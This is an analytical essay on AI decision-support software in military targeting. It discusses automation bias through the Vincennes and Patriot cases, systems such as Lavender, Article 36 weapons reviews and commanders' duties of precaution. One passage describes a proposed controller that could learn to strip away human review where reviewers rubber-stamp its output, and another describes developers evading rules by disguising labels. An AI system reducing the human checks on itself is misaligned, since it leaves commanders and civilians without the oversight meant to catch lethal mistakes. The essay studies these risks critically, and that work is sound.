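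Woodcock is less hostile to Information systems, but argues that they also shape legal reasoning. Researchers made a plastic turtle that an image classifier mistook for a rifle, and a program that counts armed men could make a similar mistake. In some past strikes, men of a certain age who carried weapons in a certain area were treated as fighters, and a model trained on records of those strikes could learn to classify people the same way. A commander who can't find out why the program counted a man as a fighter can't judge how much weight to give the count. Woodcock draws her line elsewhere, but this supports Klonowska's, because the harm begins when software classifies people, even if it gives no advice.

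### The USS Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

It is unclear whether people under pressure adopt the software's judgements. In experiments, some people follow wrong advice and others reject correct advice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as a case of correct advice being rejected, but the official inquiry does not support their claim that Aegis, the ship's combat system, had correctly identified the Iranian airliner.

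On 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship's missiles destroyed the airliner, which was carrying around 290 people.

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) relies mainly on the ship's data tapes, which show the aircraft climbing steadily and answering the ship's electronic queries only with the type of code that civilian aircraft use. Military aircraft can send that type of code too, so it did not prove that this was an airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type, and that people still had to make that judgment.

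The crew themselves misidentified the airliner. One operator had aimed a separate device for reading aircraft codes at the airliner when it was near the airport, and the device kept searching that area as the airliner flew on. The device briefly picked up a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, possibly from a military aircraft on the ground. The operator reported a possible F-14, and a colleague labeled the airliner's symbol "F-14" on the large shared screen.

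That screen could show an aircraft's label but not its current altitude, which appeared on individual consoles. Another crewman reported that the aircraft was descending while his own console showed it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the report without checking the console in front of him. "I had no reason to doubt them," he later said of his colleagues. Medical experts suggested that stress had led the crew to interpret new data to fit the attack they expected.

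The inquiry concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the system's data. Crowe was more doubtful. The aircraft was first designated "unidentified assumed hostile", and he thought the crew would have treated it the same way without the F-14 label. General George Crist, who commanded American forces in the region, thought the false report of a descent may have been pivotal.

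Crowe's first public statement repeated the crew's mistakes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, he said the aircraft was diving and was outside its normal air corridor.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's later history, *The Fog of War*, attributes more of the error to the computer. In its account, Aegis had given the airliner a new track number and reassigned its old one, 4474, to a US Navy jet. When the captain asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The inquiry's timeline gives this account some support. It records that about two minutes before the missiles hit, a crewman briefly selected track 4474, which was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots. But the inquiry attributes the false reports to stress, or to a crewman confusing range with altitude.

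*Machine Failing* (2024) also looks for causes beyond the crew. It uses the Vincennes as one of four case studies for a theory that traces military accidents to a disconnect between the people who use software and the contractors who develop it.

On any of these accounts, the Vincennes is a poor example of people rejecting a correct recommendation, since Aegis didn't make one. It is better evidence that people can ignore correct data on a display, and that a wrong label is dangerous even if a person supplied it. The display's design also mattered. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the inquiry recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen, and that the defence secretary said the navy would modify the displays.

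There was also a case of excessive trust that day. The captain of the USS Sides, a nearby frigate, correctly judged that the aircraft was an airliner. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he did not tell the Vincennes because he assumed that its Aegis radar gave its crew a better picture than he had.

The Patriot missile system is a clearer example of software's judgements prevailing. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. Brookings' *Understanding the Errors Introduced by Military AI Applications* cites a military review's figures of nine ballistic missile attacks and 41,000 aircraft sorties in the first 30 days. With real targets this rare, false alarms were likely. Brookings concludes that automation and its speed were probably enough on their own to cause the loss of the Tornado.

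According to Breaking Defense, John Hawley, an army psychologist with 35 years' experience of Patriot, argued that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated. A Patriot battery shot down the F-18 after the army had introduced measures meant to put people firmly in control, so adding a human step doesn't guarantee that anyone will stop a mistake.

CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the army's use of Patriot with the navy's use of Aegis, and finds that organisations can build automation bias into their training and doctrine. So people do sometimes adopt software's judgements under pressure, but how often depends heavily on who trained them and what they are ordered to trust.

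### Human analysts also nominate targets

A commander who approves an analyst's nomination after a two-minute briefing has also adopted someone else's judgement. Crowe defended this kind of reliance in the Vincennes case, arguing that a captain in battle can't double-check every report and has to trust his subordinates. If formal approval can conceal that software made a decision, it can also conceal that a junior sailor did. Anyone who wants stricter rules for software therefore has to explain how relying on it differs from relying on a subordinate.

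A fault in a single model can cause more errors than the same fault in one analyst. If twenty analysts share the work equally and one always mistakes crane lorries for missile launchers, about 5 per cent of the crane lorries will be mislabelled, and a colleague may notice the disagreement. If a single model does all the work and has the same fault, it may mislabel nearly all of them, and there is no second model to check its labels against. All twenty analysts could also make the same mistake, for example by relying on the same bad report, but twenty people have more chances to notice it.

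Software is also faster, so it can send mistakes to the commander at a higher rate than an analyst who prepares two nominations a day. Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, in *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, expect that a model searching satellite images could produce thousands of possible targets in seconds, far more than analysts could inspect. But they also point out that analysts get tired and that the stress of combat distorts their judgement, so a slower process may not be more accurate.

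The commander can ask an analyst how she knows something, and may hear that it came from one source she doesn't fully trust. The analyst can also volunteer a doubt. Software can list its inputs, but a neural network may offer no explanation that a commander could use. The analyst's advantage disappears if nobody asks or listens. On the Vincennes, an officer jumped up and said that the aircraft might be commercial. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge him, but nobody else in the room challenged the F-14 label.

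Software can keep better records than people do. Investigators used the tapes from the Vincennes to reconstruct the airliner's altitude second by second and to contradict several witnesses. But they could not recover what the captain and his senior advisers had done at their own consoles, because that part of the system's data was impossible to extract. An inquiry into a targeting program would have the same gap in its evidence unless someone had arranged to save what each person saw.

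The comparison with analysts is therefore a good reply to anyone who thinks human nomination is safe, but a weak reason to treat software no more strictly than analysts. An army that replaces twenty analysts with one model gets more target nominations but fewer independent opinions about each.

### Whether stricter treatment follows

Wood and colleagues accept that intelligence processing and target nomination can go equally wrong. They argue that a system's design rarely settles whether its use is permissible, because the setting and the limits on its use usually matter more. By this reasoning, a map that officers consult before every strike may deserve more testing than a program that recommends where to park spare lorries. An outdated label in a database, like the one reported at Minab, can be as deadly as a new detection. These are reasons to be stricter with some displays, but they don't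 show that militaries can be relaxed about software that picks out targets.

A stronger objection is that strict treatment could lead to more deaths. Good recommendations might lead a commander to use a smaller weapon, wait until a street is empty or notice a school. Lowrance and colleagues think that an algorithm with accurate maps and live positions for friendly forces could quickly estimate whether an attack would have unintended consequences. If such a program prevented ten mistaken strikes a month and caused two, a six-month delay for testing would mean 48 more mistaken strikes than immediate use. But without testing, nobody would know whether the program prevented more mistaken strikes than it caused. The possible benefits are therefore a good argument against a ban but a much weaker one against careful trials.

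Strict rules on one side of a line also give developers a reason to move their products to the other side. If the rules apply to any program that displays a label such as "missile launcher, 84 per cent", a developer could remove the words and colour the vehicle a darker shade of orange as the score rises. An officer would soon learn what dark orange meant. To catch this, a reviewer would have to look beyond the screen and ask what determines the colour.

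### Four hard cases

Suppose a list contains 400 names, each with a score for how likely that person is to be a fighter, and staff have time to review 40 files. The list opens in alphabetical order, and an officer sorts it by score with one click. The software had already assessed each person before the click, so the list is actionable intelligence in either order. But if names and scores are unrelated, the first 40 names in the alphabet will include only about four of the 40 highest scorers, so the click changes about 36 of the 40 files that staff review. Alphabetical order also makes staff more likely to review a man called Abbas than a man called Yusuf, but not because of any assessment of either man.

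A map that shows only "relevant" vehicles is harder to classify, because its classification depends on what "relevant" means. If it means "within ten kilometres", the map is a presentation tool. If it means "likely to be hostile", each symbol marks a vehicle as a probable threat, even without a label. The user may be unable to tell which meaning applies. Hiding the other vehicles can also remove evidence that the ones shown are civilian. Six vehicles in a tight line look like a military convoy, but if the map also showed the other 54 vehicles on the road, the user might see that the six are at the front of a traffic jam.

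If an officer asks a chat assistant which vehicle is most urgent, the answer is actionable intelligence because it singles out a possible target. It may also be a recommendation, depending on how the officer and the software interpret "urgent". The most urgent vehicle could be the one most likely to attack, the one about to drive out of range, or an ambulance that needs a clear road. A human assistant would probably ask which the officer meant. The officer can question the software's answer, as he or she could question an analyst's, but the reason the software gives may not be what produced the ranking. Saving the question with the answer would at least show a later investigator whether the officer or the software introduced the idea of urgency.

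In the last case, Lowrance and colleagues have proposed a controller that would set how much human checking each target receives. It uses the detection model's confidence and the commander's risk tolerance, each a number from 0 to 100. The commander sets the risk tolerance with a dial.

The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a number can belong partly to two categories. In the designers' example, a risk tolerance of 33 is half "low" and half "moderate", and a confidence of 66 is half "moderate" and half "high". This gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. The designers give each combination a value for human involvement: 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate and 1 for maximum. The controller then calculates the weighted average of these values. A result below 0.25 means minimum oversight, and one above 0.75 means maximum oversight.

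Suppose the designers chose these values:

| Model's confidence | Commander's risk tolerance | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Low | 1 |
| Moderate | Moderate | 0.5 |
| High | Low | 0.5 |
| High | Moderate | 0 |

The average is 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0), or 0.5, so the target gets moderate oversight. People step in only if the model's confidence or the estimated risk of unintended harm fails a strict test. If the commander turns the dial to 100, and the designers have assigned 0 to both moderate and high confidence when risk tolerance is high, the result is 0. The evidence about the target is the same, but software now carries out every step except the final authorisation, which Lowrance and colleagues always reserve for a person.

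The controller doesn't fit the distinction, since it doesn't identify targets or propose strikes. Yet it could have more influence than a program that does both, because it removes people who might have objected.

If people must inspect every detection, a queue builds up and they may start to rush, so it's reasonable to spend their time on the doubtful ones. A commander could also set the dial low in a crowded city and high when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops. But the controller removes checks where the model is confident, and a model's confidence scores may not match how often it is right. A confident mistake would reach the last reviewer without anyone having looked at it. Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to spot-check images without prompting from the AI, which would catch some of these mistakes.

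They also suggest that a later version could learn how much oversight to require, with rewards or penalties that depend on whether people had to correct its past decisions. This could go badly wrong if reviewers approved mistakes because they trusted the system, since the lack of corrections would train the controller to remove more of their checks.

### Uses for a line and for a scale

An advantage of a two-way distinction is that people can apply it before any soldier has used the software. A lawyer or purchasing officer can ask whether any output contains a claim about a particular possible target, and the answer doesn't depend on how tired or well trained the crew is. This helps them decide which products need a closer look and question a company that says its product "only displays information".

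The distinction is much less useful for comparing systems within the same category. It groups a flag that prompts soldiers to investigate with a label that they accept in seconds. It can also make the less worrying of two systems seem the more worrying. An officer who receives a strike recommendation but has the original video and an hour to consider it may think more independently than one who sees a red symbol and has six minutes to decide without the video.

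A graded scale of influence can capture those differences if staff measure the counterfactual difference, plant mistakes, and sample the cases that the program leaves out. The results would help a commander decide how much time to allow for each file, or whether officers should record their own view first. But they would apply only to the software version, type of crew, and pace of work tested. A company could also get a reassuring result by testing its product on rested experts with plenty of time.

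A military could use the distinction to decide which systems to examine and the scale to decide what safeguards each one needs. It would still have to test a sample of the remaining systems, or it would miss the map with a hidden filter and the controller that reduces human checks.

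## Legal reviews and command duties on each side of the distinction

States can already examine targeting software before anyone uses it, through the legal review of new weapons, means and methods of warfare under Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Klonowska devised her display test for this review. At the time of an attack, the law also requires a commander to verify the target and limit harm to civilians.

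Whether an algorithm presents information or provides actionable intelligence matters a good deal for the legal review but much less for the commander's duties. A commander who bombs a school must answer for that decision regardless of whether an algorithm or an old map labelled the building as military.

### What Article 36 requires

A state must carry out the review when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts something new. It must determine whether using the item would break international law "in some or all circumstances". If every use would be unlawful, the state can't field it. If only some uses would be, reviewers can attach conditions, such as a ban on using it in cities.

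In *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, Buchan (2026) explains that a state that buys software must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's or another state's. If a state develops surveillance software for its police, the duty to review it begins once the state decides that the software would also be useful in war. Reviewers must consider all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law. For a system that searches surveillance data on a whole population, this raises unsettled legal questions, such as how far the right to privacy applies in an armed conflict abroad.

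The protocol does not define "weapon", "means" or "method". According to Klonowska, its drafters left the terms open so that states could not avoid the rule by inventing tools that fell outside a definition. "Weapon" is the easiest to define, since lawyers broadly agree that it covers things made to injure people or damage objects. A method is a way of fighting, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones.

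Lawyers used to read the disputed phrase "means of warfare" as little more than another word for weapons. On that reading, a program that names targets would need review as a means of warfare only if it was part of a weapon.

Some programs are part of a weapon system. The Netherlands and Switzerland say that reviewers of a missile system must consider any targeting sensor installed as part of it. Buchan treats Iron Dome, Israel's air defence system, as a single weapon system because it detects a rocket, predicts where it will land and intercepts it in one continuous process. Lavender is different because people use its output in a separate process of planning and approval. It therefore needs a review only if it counts as a means or method of warfare.

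### Whether targeting software is a means of warfare

The most influential modern definition of means of warfare comes from Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out legal reviews for the British armed forces. In 2003 he defined them as equipment that is not itself a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability of the force" that owns it. A mine-clearing vehicle qualifies because it opens a route for attacking troops, even though it doesn't harm the enemy itself.

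The case for reviewing target-finding software seems at least as strong. If Israel's software sped up the search for targets in Gaza as much as Kohavi said, few items of equipment have had a larger effect on what a force could attack. The word "direct" complicates the case, because fuel lorries also make attacks possible and hardly anyone thinks each new model needs a legal review.

Buchan applies the narrower test from the 2017 SIPRI report that Klonowska also cites. Under this test, Article 36 covers surveillance systems if they process information used in targeting. He concludes that it does not cover software for mapping terrain or navigating aircraft and ships. He thinks it does cover Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy?, even though people make the final decisions, because these systems help people find enemy fighters and buildings.

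The two tests usually agree, but they can differ because Buchan's depends on how people use the software and the display test depends on what the software produces. If staff use a terrain map to work out which valleys could hide a missile launcher, the map now supplies information for targeting, even though Buchan puts terrain mapping outside the rule and nobody has changed the program. The display test would still treat the map as a presentation tool.

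The strike on the school at Minab is a harder case, because software that only showed planners an outdated database entry would count as a presentation tool. A test based on how software is used works better here, because a system that can cause missiles to hit the wrong building should be checked whether or not it contains a detector.

Compared with the narrower display test, such a test could be too broad, covering almost every tool a targeting officer uses, including an ordinary spreadsheet.

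Blanchard and Bruun found in 2025 that it was unclear how far Article 36 covers decision-support systems, and that states and experts had not addressed the question systematically. They report that the ICRC wants reviews of both software built into a weapon platform, which it regards as a means of warfare, and software that influences how forces use weapons, which it regards as a method of warfare.

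The ICRC's second category could be useful. Dutch and Swiss officials limit "method" to the general way a force uses a weapon or means, not the tactics of particular soldiers. An army-wide rule that officers may adopt a program's list without examining the evidence would seem to qualify. Reviewers could then examine the rule as well as the software, which matters because the rule may have caused more of the harm than the software in the reported use of Lavender.

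### Klonowska's four criteria

Klonowska proposes four criteria for deciding whether an item needs review. She words them differently in her blog post and in the book chapter it is based on.

| Criterion | Blog post | Book chapter |
|---|---|---|
| First | The item or its intended use could break international law | It poses a challenge to the application of the law of armed conflict |
| Second | It is integral to military decisions and operations, such as targeting | It is integral to military decision-making |
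| Third | It provides actionable information | It has a significant impact on military operations |
| Fourth | Its makers or users intend it for the conduct of hostilities | It contributes to critical offensive capabilities |

The chapter and the blog post differ most on the third criterion. A shared map that shows patrol reports without interpreting them could meet the chapter's version if every unit relies on it, because it would then have a significant impact on operations. It would fail the blog post's version because it only displays information. Asking whether software only displays information is therefore one way to judge whether it has a significant impact, and the chapter's wording leaves room for others.

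The fourth criterion also changes. A program that warns of an incoming attack is plainly for use in hostilities, but showing that it adds to a force's offensive capabilities would take some argument.

In the chapter, an item must meet all four criteria. The blog post is less clear. Klonowska writes that a risk of breaking the law is already a reason for review, then sets out further tests for items that can comply. But her summary uses "and" to join a risk of non-compliance, a role in critical decisions and a significant effect on information. A lawyer who wanted to exclude a program from review could use the stricter reading, that all three conditions are required.

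One of her examples shows why she includes software that never acts alone. A facial-recognition program misidentifies certain women more often than other people, though its overall error rate is low. If soldiers treat its matches as an essential part of targeting, some of their final decisions may be unlawful, even though a person makes each one. A review could find the pattern before anyone acted on a false match, while an individual commander would probably never see enough cases to notice it.

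A scholar proposed these criteria, and they do not bind any state. Her strongest argument is that many states already review cyber tools. But a government could accept those reviews and still resist reviewing decision-support tools, because a person can refuse to act on their output.

### What a reviewer can require

For some systems, a reviewer can set useful conditions. Buchan imagines an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes fighters from civilians well at low speed on stable ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed in rain. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to circumstances in which it performs well.

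Buchan also suggests conditions for Where's Daddy?, which tracks people to their homes. Using the program as intended therefore creates a clear risk to families. He suggests that reviewers warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Reviewers should also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer people are at home or using a smaller weapon.

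Buchan says that when technical experts can't show that an AI system is predictable, reviewers may have to insist on direct human control at all times. This common safeguard adds little for a decision-support system, where a person already makes every decision. A more useful condition would address the quality of those decisions, for example by requiring a minimum time for each file or a second source of evidence.

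Reviewers also assess an item's normal or expected use and set aside possible misuse. Suppose the manual for a targeting program requires analysts to investigate every name, but they spend 20 seconds on each. The military could call this misuse, which the reviewer did not have to consider. But if the program will produce 400 names a day for a team of ten, each analyst will have 40 names to check in a 12-hour shift, or about 18 minutes for each. A reviewer who knows the planned staffing can therefore predict hurried checks. It would be reasonable to count them as expected use, even if they depart from the manual.

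Buchan points out that a neural network may distinguish fighters from civilians very well in trials without anyone being able to explain why, so its success may be due more to luck than to sound design. An enemy can also exploit its weaknesses, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. A reviewer who saw only the average accuracy would miss both risks.

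### Few known reviews, and an American exception

More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. Most reviews are also secret, so outsiders usually can't tell whether a state examined a particular program or what it concluded.

Neither Israel nor the United States is a party to Additional Protocol I, although the dispute over targeting software is largely about their systems. Both still carry out legal reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Israel calls reviews the best way to ensure that a state uses only lawful means of warfare, but does not say they are compulsory.

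Buchan thinks a narrower duty binds all states. The Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for the law of armed conflict, and he argues that a state can't do that if it fields tools without checking them. This duty applies only before a state puts the tool into use and covers only the law of armed conflict, while Article 36 starts earlier and covers more law.

Another limit, Buchan reports, is that the United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not means and methods of warfare in general. He quotes a 1979 US Army regulation that defined a weapon system as only the weapon and the components that directly cause injury or damage. A program that puts a box around a lorry on an analyst's screen would fall outside that definition, so an American lawyer could review a missile without reviewing the software that proposed its target.

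Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, comes closer to covering such functions. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development website, the Pentagon reissued it on 25 January 2023. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

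The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons to include those with software that tracks and identifies potential targets, cues them to operators or prioritises targets that operators have selected, as long as operators still decide which targets to engage. An actionable-intelligence system performs many of the same functions, but the directive governs only weapon systems. It therefore covers a detection algorithm inside a missile launcher, but probably not the same algorithm in a stand-alone program that runs on a headquarters computer and sends its results to people.

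### When a retrained model counts as new

Article 36 applies only to what is "new", and software changes far more often than guns do. Buchan argues that a material change makes an existing item new. Altering a program that defends a military's own network so that it can pursue attackers into theirs is a material change, but making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel is not. He therefore rejects the view that states must review AI systems continuously.

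The Australian defence department's 2024 guide takes a broader approach to autonomous weapons, extending legal reviews from the first idea through purchase and service. Britain's policy, as Buchan quotes it, calls for a further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability, which seems a lower threshold than Buchan's own.

Klonowska's research suggests that the difference matters in practice. Her 2026 thesis describes an ongoing process of modifying, retraining and fine-tuning military AI, which she calls "tinkering". In an interview with the University of Amsterdam, she said that engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the interface, the data and the models. She added that militaries usually can't test the updated systems adequately, and that a small change to the code can have large consequences.

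A state that fully reviewed every update would struggle to keep up, since weekly updates to one program would require 52 reviews a year. Buchan's test avoids this, but someone has to recognise that a change is material, which can be hard to tell from a description of the update. For example, an engineer might record an update as "retrained on new data" when it also raised the false-positive rate by a few percentage points. When targets are rare, as in the invented population described earlier, a rise of that size can cut the share of correct flags by two thirds.

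Some important changes involve no new code. An officer who lowers a threshold from 80 to 60 may cause the program to nominate thousands more people. Buchan says that whether a change is material depends on the facts, and it would be hard to call this one minor. A designer could also move an existing score from a hidden menu to the top of the screen, which might change the model's influence on the user without changing its accuracy.

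A workable compromise would be to judge changes by their measured effects. The first review could set limits, such as a maximum false-positive rate on a fixed set of test cases and a minimum threshold. Engineers would run the same test after each update, and a result outside the limits would trigger a new legal review. Buchan quotes experts at a 2023 meeting on autonomous weapons, who said that users who know the conditions reviewers assumed can better tell when another review is necessary. Fixed tests would still miss some faults, especially if the war moved to a place unlike the test data, so staff would also have to update the test cases.

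### Precautions with a ranked list

A commander who receives the program's output still has duties, however thorough the review. Article 57 of the protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks this rule probably binds all states as customary law. The United States also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The Lieber Institute's *Fighting at Machine Speed* quotes that duty from the Pentagon's law of war manual and applies it to using AI to decide whether to fire back at enemy artillery.

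Much of the debate has concerned how much time or knowledge the person at the screen has, but Wolf looks for precautions that people could take earlier. Before anyone sees a list, somebody has decided what class of people forces may attack, how to sort people into that class, and which features to use. Afterwards, somebody has to find the listed person on the ground. A mistake at any of these points can kill a civilian, so he argues that the duty to verify applies to all of them.

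He gives the example of a factory. Staff gather good evidence that it is a lawful target, but to protect the pilots, commanders order them to attack from so high that they can't tell it from nearby civilian factories. The careful legal work is useless if the bomb hits a civilian factory instead.

Wolf also notes that targeting with a system such as Lavender creates two chances for error, where ordinary procedures usually create one. A soldier who meets a man in enemy uniform only has to classify him as an enemy soldier, and a pilot sent to destroy a particular bridge only has to identify it. With such a system, staff classify a man from data and later have to identify and locate the same man. The second step can fail even if the first was correct, for example if the man has given his phone to his brother. If each step is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, only 81 per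 cent of attacks will be aimed at the right kind of person in the right place.

The duty covers only "feasible" precautions, which Wolf reads as allowing states to weigh the military disadvantage of a precaution against the civilian lives it could save. If analysts need ten minutes to obtain a second image, that may be too long when a launcher is about to fire at a city. When the target is a low-ranking fighter asleep at home, the delay would do little military harm, and the image could reveal that his sister's family has moved in.

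Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time available for checks can't use the lack of time as an excuse for leaving them out. A headquarters that buys software to find eighty targets a day without adding reviewers has created its own six-minute limit, which it could avoid by hiring more reviewers or examining fewer targets. A commander has a much better excuse when an enemy attacks without warning and leaves little time for checks.

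### The reasonable commander

The legal test for proportionality is whether a reasonable commander, with the information reasonably available at the time, could have reached the same judgement. The test allows for the pressure and confusion of battle and does not require commanders to be right every time, but an honest belief is not enough if no competent commander would have shared it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, worries that software will weaken this judgement by turning it into a comparison of numbers.

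A ranked list gives a commander less information than its order suggests. Dorsey notes in *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* (2026) that a system may offer a few targets without showing how many alternatives it evaluated or how it ranked them. The first name can also act as an anchor, pulling later judgements towards it. An officer who first sees a man ranked number one may still think of him as important after learning that he is a driver.

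Casualty estimates can anchor people too. To send difficult cases to more senior officers, American forces once required their approval for any strike expected to kill more civilians than a cut-off value. A cut-off of ten did not mean that ten deaths were lawful, but Dorsey fears that commanders came to see any number below it as acceptable. The Pentagon had dropped the cut-offs from its doctrine by 2018, but software that displays "expected deaths: 8, limit: 10" in green would revive the problem.

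According to Dorsey, commanders should first take every feasible precaution, then assess proportionality only for the civilian harm they can't avoid. A program that starts by assessing whether, for example, eight civilian deaths would be excessive skips checking whether waiting until evening would prevent them all.

Dorsey and Bo apply these concerns to the reported Israeli systems, focusing on the duty to take precautions. They argue that speed, system errors and people's mental shortcuts can together constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement in legally significant decisions. Each can make the others worse. An analyst who would notice an error in an hour may miss it in a six-minute review, particularly after just approving thirty correct names.

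A reasonable commander can't treat a place on the list as proof. She should find out what evidence supports the name, whether any of it came from a source other than the program, and whether the person or building has changed since. She needs some idea of how often the program has been wrong in similar conditions, though she doesn't need to understand the mathematics. If nobody can tell her the error rate, that is a reason to demand more evidence.

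A commander has the same duties when she uses a plain map. If she sees an unmarked building on live video, she must still find out what it is. The video makes it obvious that she doesn't know, whereas a label from an actionable-intelligence system appears to supply the answer. Such a system doesn't increase her legal duty, but it may make it easier for her to believe that she has already met it.

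The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia said, in a report that Wolf quotes, that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. Her responsibility therefore extends beyond the information on her own screen. A commander who arranges to receive the program's names without their sources can't easily complain later that the sources were unavailable.

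### The argument that existing checks are enough

Defenders of Israel's systems object that critics treat an early stage of the targeting process as the whole. An article in JUSTICE, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, says the Israeli military uses AI only to gather intelligence, and that later stages include corroboration and review by legal advisers, who check the facts as well as the law. On this view, the software is closer to an intelligence source than to a weapon, and what matters is whether people verify its output.

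This argument is good if the later checks are real and independent. The officers who described brief reviews of Lavender's names dispute that the checks always were. But early precautions would help even if they were. Suppose 40 of 100 nominations are wrong and later staff catch nine mistakes in ten, leaving four mistaken targets. If developers halve the program's errors, the same checks leave two. Wolf's case for precautions at every stage therefore doesn't depend on the worst accounts of Gaza being true.

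Commanders may also have a duty to use good software, since they must consider information from all available sources. If a reliable program could show that a building had become a school, a commander who refused to consult it might fail to take a feasible precaution. The argument is stronger for programs that warn of civilians than for programs that find more people to attack, although one product may do both.

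The Minab strike shows how hard it can be to connect a legal argument to a particular program. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) begin *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* with the strike, but *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, cautions that the likely cause was outdated intelligence and not AI itself. The cause makes little difference to the duty to verify, since checking a recent photograph was feasible either way, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to use Minab as evidence for reviewing AI under Article 36.

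### Proposals and the limits of UN talks

The ICRC recommends designing decision-support systems so that users can understand and challenge the output and check it against another source. Users also need training in the system's weaknesses, enough time to deliberate and a practical way to disregard its output. The ICRC is particularly cautious about tools that recommend actions or make predictions. Its concerns therefore cover software on both sides of Woodcock's line between information and recommendations, since a prediction that a man will attack tomorrow gives information without recommending an action.

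Governments have mostly agreed on more general language. The Cove contrasts the American phrase with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care". None of these phrases specifies how long a person must spend on a target or what evidence they must see. The phrases can therefore apply to different situations, but an outsider would struggle to use them to show that a two-minute review was inadequate.

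The main UN talks on weapons and autonomy do not cover decision support software. Dorsey notes that since 2013 the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular weapons, have dealt only with lethal autonomous weapons. A working definition from November 2024 describes systems that identify or select a target and engage it "without intervention by a human user". Software that gives its results to a person falls outside that definition. Blanchard and Bruun found in mid-2025 that no international forum was dedicated to regulating decision support, though the UN General Assembly and a separate series of summits were discussing military AI more broadly. In January 2026 Dorsey was still urging such bodies to look beyond autonomous weapons.

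Blanchard and Bruun set out three options:

- States could add decision support to the autonomous-weapons talks and draw on a decade of experience there. But those talks deliberately avoid focusing on AI, and the new subject could either overload them or shrink to the few systems that most resemble weapons.
- They could start a separate process, which could also learn from rules for AI in medicine and policing. It would take time to agree on its scope, and its rules might contradict those for autonomous weapons.
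- They could take no specific approach and rely on general principles for military AI. This would be flexible, but the principles would probably be too vague to deal with a particular risk such as hurried approval.

Blanchard and Bruun think that the evidence could justify any of these and that the choice will depend on what governments will support. They recommend that states at least consider a dedicated process, apply what they have learned about human control of autonomous weapons, and fund research into problems that the talks on those weapons have neglected.

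If states agree on strict rules for autonomous weapons alone, militaries would also have an incentive to avoid those rules by adding an operator who must approve each target. The working definition would then no longer cover the system, even if the operator approved every target within a second.
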